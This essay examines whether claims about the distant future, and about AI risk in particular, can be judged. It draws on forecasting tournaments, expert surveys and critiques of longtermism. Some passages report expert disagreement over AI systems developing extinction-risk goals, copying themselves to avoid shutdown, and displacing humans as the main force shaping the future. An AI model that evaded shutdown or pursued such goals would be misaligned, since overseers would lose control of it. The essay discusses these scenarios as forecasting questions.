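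Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that climate change and the risks of AI differ only in degree. Forecasting the climate of 2100 also requires guesses about future batteries, politics and migration, yet nobody concludes that we should ignore climate change. Masrani replied that climate scientists rely on physical laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, whereas AI forecasts rely on trends.

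Masrani has a point, but physical laws let us predict only how much warming to expect from a given amount of greenhouse gas. How much gas people will emit depends on what they invent and choose to do. Masrani himself doubts detailed climate forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead. His distinction therefore separates the physical part of a forecast from the human part, and most forecasts that matter contain both.

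Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum*, also defended a more mathematical objection, that the average value of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism"* replied that the same reasoning would mean we can't predict anything, yet people predict many things better than chance. An average can be defined even when there are infinitely many possibilities. If you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, there is no limit to how many tosses you might need, but the average is two.

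### Can we give odds on a discovery we can't describe?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's second statement is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and nobody knows now, then nobody knows it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells his class they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. His reason is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

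According to the article, it is still reasonable to expect unforeseen discoveries to change history, as they have in the past, but this is a conjecture, and Popper did not prove it by logic. The article also mentions, but doesn't rely on, the reply that people can foresee an invention in outline. In the early twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it.

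We can also estimate how often discoveries arrive without knowing what they will contain. Davidson took a rate of about one in 170 a year from the history of famous mathematical problems. If that rate stays constant, the chance that mathematicians will solve a particular problem within fifty years is

1 − (169/170)⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

Nobody needs to know the proof to estimate this 26% chance. Deutsch could answer that the rate depends on future knowledge, since someone may invent a much better way of doing mathematics. He would be right, so 26% is only a reasonable degree of confidence for someone who knows the past rate and little else. It is not a fixed property of the problem, like the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour. Deutsch's real disagreement is with using probabilities of this kind at all. Popper's argument doesn't settle that disagreement, because we can have some information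 about when a discovery might come without knowing what it will be.

How much we can say about when an advance will come depends on the kind of work it needs. *Overconfident Pessimism* borrows a distinction between "grind" and "insight" from two AI researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. An example of grind is the work of thousands of engineers making small improvements to computer chips, which produced a fairly steady trend for decades. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, needs an insight, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when it will come. It isn't always clear which kind a problem needs. One commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* thought engineers might achieve nuclear fusion through grind alone, but admitted that the line is hard to draw before anyone has the details.

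The 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation that Tetlock and colleagues scored are also evidence that useful odds are possible. But countries that build nuclear weapons are mostly acquiring knowledge that others already have, so those forecasts provide little evidence about whether we can predict discoveries that are new to everyone.

### Four kinds of claim

How much Popper's argument weakens a claim depends on what sort of claim it is.

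| Kind of claim | Example | Effect of Popper's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Specific dated event | "The first fusion power station will open in 2061." | Strong, if the event requires a discovery |
| Trend | "People will live a year longer every decade until 2200." | Strong over centuries, because new knowledge can change what causes the trend |
| Limit set by physics | "No spacecraft will reach the nearest star within four years of leaving Earth." | Almost none, unless physicists are wrong about the law |
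| Conditional | "If this reactor loses its cooling water, its core will melt." | Little, since Popper exempted such claims |

Physical limits can refute a claim about the distant future without our having to predict what people will learn. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and nothing travels faster than light, so nobody can settle all of it by the year 3000. Physical limits are much less useful for showing that something will happen. Physics may allow people to settle the galaxy within ten million years, but whether they do depends on what they discover and want.

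Conditional claims are often the easiest to examine. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* observed that an engineer can warn that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Conditional claims about societies are less reliable because people react to events in new ways, as in Deutsch's example of nuclear power and carbon dioxide. Still, we can test some of them without waiting centuries. Naimisha Forest reports that the researcher Peter Turchin builds mathematical models of how societies change and checks their predictions against historical data.

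Many strong claims about the distant future combine different kinds of claim. "Humanity will probably destroy itself by 2200 with a weapon nobody has invented yet" contains a conditional claim about what such a weapon could do, and forecasts that someone will invent it and that someone will use it. A reader can be fairly sure of the conditional claim and have very little idea whether either forecast is right.

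### What we can't know about a billion years from now

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, gives three arguments that nobody is justified in believing that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible good influence on the world more than a billion years from now.

The first starts from the possibility that the universe lasts forever. If you raise your hand, you disturb some particles, which disturb others, and the effects never end. Eventually they will include infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones. If giving a million dollars to charity does an immediate amount of good m, its total value is

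m + ∞ − ∞

which is undefined. Spending the money on burning down a neighbour's house has an undefined total too, so we can't compare them. Even a 0.1% chance that the universe is like this makes the whole calculation undefined.

The second argument is that we have no idea which actions would turn out well. Longtermists usually assume that avoiding a nuclear war would be good for the distant future, but Schwitzgebel invents a story in which a war would be better. In the story, the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but frightens any survivors into being more careful, so the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving those years is then 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it. He also suggests that if humans died out peacefully, they might leave room for gentler descendants of dolphins. He doesn't want either to happen,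 but he argues that such stories are easy to invent and that we have no good way to choose between them.

The third argument allows that we might know which actions help, but holds that the help would almost certainly not last. Suppose that in every century there is a 50% chance that something cancels out the good effects of your action. The chance that they last for a billion years is one in 2^10,000,000. Schwitzgebel then tries much kinder assumptions. He gives a 1% chance that humanity becomes safe and fixes good values in place within 10,000 years, with only a 1% chance of losing the benefit in each million years after that. The chance that it lasts is then

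0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 2.3 million

This still leaves out the chance that your own action made any difference in the first 10,000 years.

A longtermist can answer that even a tiny chance is worth taking if enough lives depend on it. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models how our influence fades with time and finds that longtermism does well if we simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible assumptions, it does so only because of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

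None of the three arguments gives us much reason to dismiss claims about the next few decades. The first doesn't depend on how far away the future is. Taken literally, it implies that we can't calculate the value of any choice, including what to do tomorrow, so Schwitzgebel concludes that we need a different method or a cut-off date. If we ignore everything after some date, we can compare the charity with the arson again.

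The second argument fails over shorter periods because we can rule out most of the strange stories. As Schwitzgebel says, no descendants of dolphins will build a civilisation on their own within a thousand years, and a nuclear war would probably make those thousand years worse. The third argument depends on a small risk adding up over millions of centuries. Even if an effect has a 50% chance of disappearing in each century, it has about an 81% chance of lasting thirty years.

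Schwitzgebel therefore supports taking climate change and AI risk seriously for the sake of people living six hundred years from now. He thinks our ignorance becomes complete at some point between a thousand and a billion years ahead, but he doesn't know when. His arguments are about the effects of our actions, and some forecasts don't depend on those effects. For example, he thinks it's a good guess that the Sun will still exist in a billion years.

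### If nobody can know, can anyone say no?

If nobody can know what the world will be like in 2200, then nobody can know that it will be much like today's. Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. But if the growth of knowledge makes that prediction nonsensical, then the prediction that we won't have AGI in the next 50 years is nonsensical too.

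Muehlhauser criticised scientists who call the future unpredictable but still set "strong lower bounds" on how long a technology will take. He thought people who know little about a subject should widen their range of dates in both directions, not shift it later. A commenter suggested that such scientists agree with both "We know very little about the future" and "it is fifty years away" because both sound serious and sceptical, not because they have estimated anything.

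Scott Alexander called a related mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He accused the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning this way about AI.

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw how printing would change the world, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", by which he meant treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He also warned that people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become pessimists, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it could hold together.

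But Cowen didn't say that uncertainty makes AI safe. He expected great upheavals, supported research on making AI safe and had paid for some of it. He wanted to go ahead because he thought the calm of recent decades was about to end anyway, and Americans might as well get some benefit from the change. Alexander's summary leaves this reasoning out. Cowen is more open to criticism for saying that the good would considerably outweigh the bad, because that is also a long-range forecast, and agnosticism about the future can't support it.

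Alexander tried three ways of turning uncertainty into a low probability of disaster, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth.

- Things that might kill all of humanity have rarely or never done so. But we have no record of starships, and for AI we can choose between records. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, but by Alexander's count there have been about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species appeared, and each time it wiped out the one before it.
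- There are a hundred possible outcomes and death is only one of them, so its chance is 1%. But we can make the figure as small as we like by inventing more outcomes, and they need not be equally likely.
- Nobody has proved that the ship is dangerous, so the chance is zero. Alexander compared this to doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when there was no evidence against it either.

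He then claimed that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A sceptic can fairly reject this, because trading with us, studying us and killing us can't each have a 50% chance of being the aliens' only aim. Which outcome gets 50% depends on how we phrase the question, and Alexander criticised counting outcomes for much the same reason.

So ignorance doesn't require even odds. The sceptic can give a wide range, such as 0.1% to 20%, or decline to give any figure. She may also have good reason to ignore the claim in practice. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a critic other than Masrani, compares speculative estimates about the far future to hunches about the stock market. An investor may believe Indian shares will beat all others next year, but he will probably do better if he ignores his hunch and holds a broad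 mix of shares.

The same essay gives an example of what can follow from trusting such estimates. If we expect 10^24 future lives, it would be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0000000000005%. A person can refuse to spend this without claiming to know that humanity won't last long. The essay's author still supports well-tested ways of reducing the risk.

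Ignoring a claim is easiest to defend when acting on it would be expensive and nobody could tell whether the action had worked. It is harder to defend when the claim concerns the next few decades and someone can check part of it now. If an engineer warns that a dam may fail within forty years, the town below can't dismiss the warning by saying the future is unknowable, because it can have the concrete inspected.

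## How have these heuristics fared on claims about AI?

Sceptics who say that predictions about AI always fail usually have in mind the field's first two decades, when people were right to doubt the dates its founders gave. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told a British research council that the field had fallen far short of its promises.

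Muehlhauser reviewed this history for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and concluded that hopes for human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate even the best-known predictions of that time. For example, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference wrote that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of several problems, but people often say they promised to solve intelligence in one summer. After 1973 few experts said to expect human-level AI soon, and the boom of the 1980s was mainly about selling programs that imitated specialists' decisions. Many of the famous failures therefore come from a few colleagues who shared assumptions, so they should count for less than the same number of independent failures.

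Surveys of AI researchers have given earlier and earlier dates for human-level AI, although the old joke that it is always twenty years away implies that the dates should get later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports four surveys in which the group AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in 2016 (45 years away), 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024 (18 years away). These answers are poor evidence about the real date. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and when AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the answer was 2098.

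### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has carefully tested how well people forecast developments in AI. Its *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about the next year or two. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

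By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared these outcomes with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Three were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

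| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts assigned two to four times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters put the odds against the olympiad result at more than forty to one, only three years ahead. They had spent months on the tournament, so their low estimate didn't come from refusing to examine the question. Their forecast shows that a general expectation of slow change can fail badly when one technology is moving fast.

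The same people made the opposite mistake about clean energy, where they expected too much progress. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Assuming that people underestimate new technology would have improved the AI forecasts but made the energy forecasts worse.

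The overall scores also give sceptics some support. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

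Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute took this as a sign that experts were substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out below the article that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier systems had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the leap was smaller than it looked.

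The panel came closer in the spring of 2026, but an AI model nearly reached its year-end forecast before the survey had closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to matter more to society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and that the superforecasters had moved about twice as far.

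### When would AI match the forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts a 2025 disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, while Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

In August 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and he doubted that they were even the right tool. A year later he reversed his opinion in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because the models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. In July 2026 the institute had announced that AI systems were probably level with skilled humans on its own test. The Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best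 human forecasters* that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time.

AI systems have not clearly overtaken people at forecasting yet. In a separate contest in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every AI system. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

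Silver's estimate now looks far too long and Cowen's looks about right, at least for ordinary questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that nobody has yet shown the same skill on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. When the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse.

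The forecasters disagree about how well they predicted this. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for its forecasters' views on when AI would beat them. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the tournament scores don't depend on which side summarized those views better.

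### What eight weeks of argument changed

The institute ran its most direct test of examining the arguments in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it might well do so. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse so deep that civilisation does not recover for at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

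For eight weeks they read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for the roots of their disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), the institute reported how little this moved them:

| Group | Median chance of catastrophe at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
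| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the five-point fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4's release. At the end, the two groups' odds still differed by a factor of about 200.

These sceptics had plainly examined the argument, and each group could summarise the other's case well. So we can't assume that people who dismiss the risk would change their minds if they read more. But the institute picked participants because they disagreed strongly, and 22 people are too few to show how most readers would respond.

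Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. To someone in 1950 that would have sounded like the absurd part. They disagreed about what comes afterwards:

- how long it will take AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
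- whether killing every living person would still be hard for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

When the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or lead to very low human wellbeing in that time.

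The two groups reached these numbers from different base rates. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

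The institute asked both groups to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. In the institute's example, a sceptic gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If the sign appears, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement will therefore probably remain after 2030.

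Some sceptics gave low estimates but still took the risk seriously. One said that a 1% risk was high. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die just as they would to a 25% chance. People who hear only that superforecasters reject AI doom could easily assume that these sceptics were unconcerned.

### Estimates for 2100

No events have tested anyone's estimates of AI's long-run effects on humanity. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, given different rates of AI progress before 2030.

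| AI progress before 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on any long-term risk, so the resolved forecasts tell us little about whose long-term views to trust. The superforecasters' mistake about the olympiad is a reason to distrust their short-range forecasts about AI, but it is very little reason to raise their estimate of extinction from 1% to 6%.

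Estimates can also depend more on how a question is worded than on what respondents know. In a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in X") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute said the result surprised everyone there, but he expected a smaller effect among specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a smaller effect could change the estimates enormously.

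The experts' 6% estimate also depends on which experts took part, so it needs as much caution as expert ridicule of a claim. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of effective altruists, who tend to take these risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

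### Cegłowski's technical claims, ten years later

Cegłowski's talk, posted on Idle Words, is better known for the robed visitors, but he also made several claims in it about how AI works. He gave the talk in October 2016, so we can now check some of them.

Cegłowski said that AI was succeeding because engineers fed huge amounts of data to fairly simple neural networks, and that the breakthroughs depended more on data than on radically new algorithms. He was largely right. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises a report in which an international panel of experts credits the main advances of the past five years to ever more data and computing power. But Cegłowski had offered this as a reason to doubt that AI would become dangerously capable. He could not tell from it how far the method would go, and the same method has since produced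 systems that are transforming mathematics and programming, which people had believed to be beyond AI's reach.

His next claim was that no one could repeatedly adjust a trained network to make it better, except by retraining it on more data. This has held up less well. As data and computing power became harder to add, developers turned to systems that reason for longer before they answer. Forecasting companies also improve their systems by changing the instructions and information they give them. They show an AI only the news from before a past event, see how a change would have altered its forecast, and try again.

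In those examples people choose the changes. AI companies now also use their own systems for much of their programming and some of their research. Cegłowski found it implausible that such a system would improve itself repeatedly, and ever faster, until it far surpassed humans. We can't yet say whether he was right about that.

Cegłowski also expected that any AI would have to learn from the world and from people at human speed, perhaps for decades. MIRI replied that a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years sees about 100,000 in all, while Britain's National Health Service deals with that many in roughly 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's records would therefore have about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. MIRI has turned out to be right about skills that a machine can learn from text and records, as the year that changed de Neufville's mind suggests,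 but Cegłowski may still be right about skills that take practice in the physical world.

Finally, he compared worrying about AI to string theory, a branch of physics known for being hard to test, because nobody could run experiments on the danger with the technology of 2016. Some parts of the argument can now be tested. The sceptics and the worried participants in the institute's project could name tests of self-copying and shutdown avoidance that would change their minds. But nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a machine far more intelligent than people would destroy humanity.

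Some of his other claims are harder to mark:

| Cegłowski in 2016 | MIRI's reply | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| "General intelligence" has no clear meaning. | The argument still works if we name the particular abilities instead. | The meaning is still a problem. Two similar survey questions produced dates 56 years apart. |
| Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, so a brilliant machine may be unable to control people. | A machine with an internet connection could hire someone to do the job. | Nobody has a machine that is as far above people as Hawking was above his cat. |
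| Complex minds have complex motives, and a brilliant machine might just be lazy. | A complicated organisation can still pursue one simple aim, such as profit. | We can't judge this for machines that don't exist yet. |
| Intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation, and chip designers on a desert island couldn't make chips. | Machines can share everything they learn and run as many copies. | Early evidence is mixed. The ten best forecasting systems nearly matched the professionals as a team, but a team of all 274 did much worse. |

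He also argued that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of building a safe superintelligence. Readers who accept this should probably be more worried about AI. MIRI agreed with the premise and took it as a reason to design systems that could withstand their makers' mistakes.

### The enthusiasts' record

People who made bold claims about AI have plenty of misses too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven prominent predictions, of which five had reached a verdict by September 2026. Four of the five had failed:

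- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 came true. The site's anonymous compilers chose the loudest predictions they could find, so one in five isn't a base rate for AI forecasts in general, though the five are a fair sample of what a newspaper reader would have heard. On the logarithmic score, a reader who gave each of the five a 1% chance would have done worse than one who gave each 50%, because the olympiad prediction came true. A reader who gave each 20% would have done better than both.

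In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025. They found that most of the events were on schedule, but that measurable quantities had advanced at only about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the story's two years of progress would take about three. These results supported adding a year or so to every date, but not dismissing the whole story as fantasy. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the same group's timelines had become slightly shorter again.

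Forecasters on Metaculus have also pushed back their estimate of when the first general AI system will arrive. Their median was around 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, so the predicted date moved back about as fast as time passed.

### Sceptics who named the weak step

Some of today's best-known sceptics have studied the argument closely and say which part they reject. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into useful products, and other people must reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI's test scores are a good measure of its usefulness,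 because a lawyer's job, for example, does not consist of answering exam questions.

All the surprises on mathematics and programming tests are consistent with their view, since they never claimed that scores would rise slowly. Their view would be in doubt if AI took over hospitals, courts and power grids within a few years, or if companies under pressure from competitors stopped being cautious about giving AI control. Narayanan has also helped to make such disputes testable by co-writing the white paper on the institute's expert panel.

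In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad rejected a different step, the claim that self-improving AI systems will soon become vastly more intelligent than people. He argued that the claim depends on a kind of growth we have little reason to expect. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers find the easy ones, some parts of the work can't go faster however clever the researcher is, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability.

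We can see what is at stake with invented numbers. Suppose that an AI takes one year to double its own ability, and that it then does research twice as fast. If the next doubling takes three times as much research, it will need a year and a half, and each later doubling will take half as long again as the one before. Progress slows down. If the next doubling takes only one and a half times as much research, it will need nine months, and the doublings keep getting quicker. The total time for any number of them is then less than

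1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 years

until something outside this simple model, such as a shortage of chips, gets in the way. So the dispute turns largely on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly AI gets better at it. That is something researchers can try to measure. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam looked for signs of such an acceleration in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

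If these critics are wrong, a reader can find the mistake. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His remark is much harder to evaluate, because he assumed that the danger is very far away, which is the point in dispute, and gave no date or probability that anyone could check.

The second half of Cegłowski's talk has the same weakness. He says that believers in superintelligence are grandiose and that some of Silicon Valley's rich men think they are Batman. Both could be true whether or not anyone can improve a trained network without more data. Ten years later, we can check his claim about networks, but his remark about Batman is still not evidence of what AI will do.
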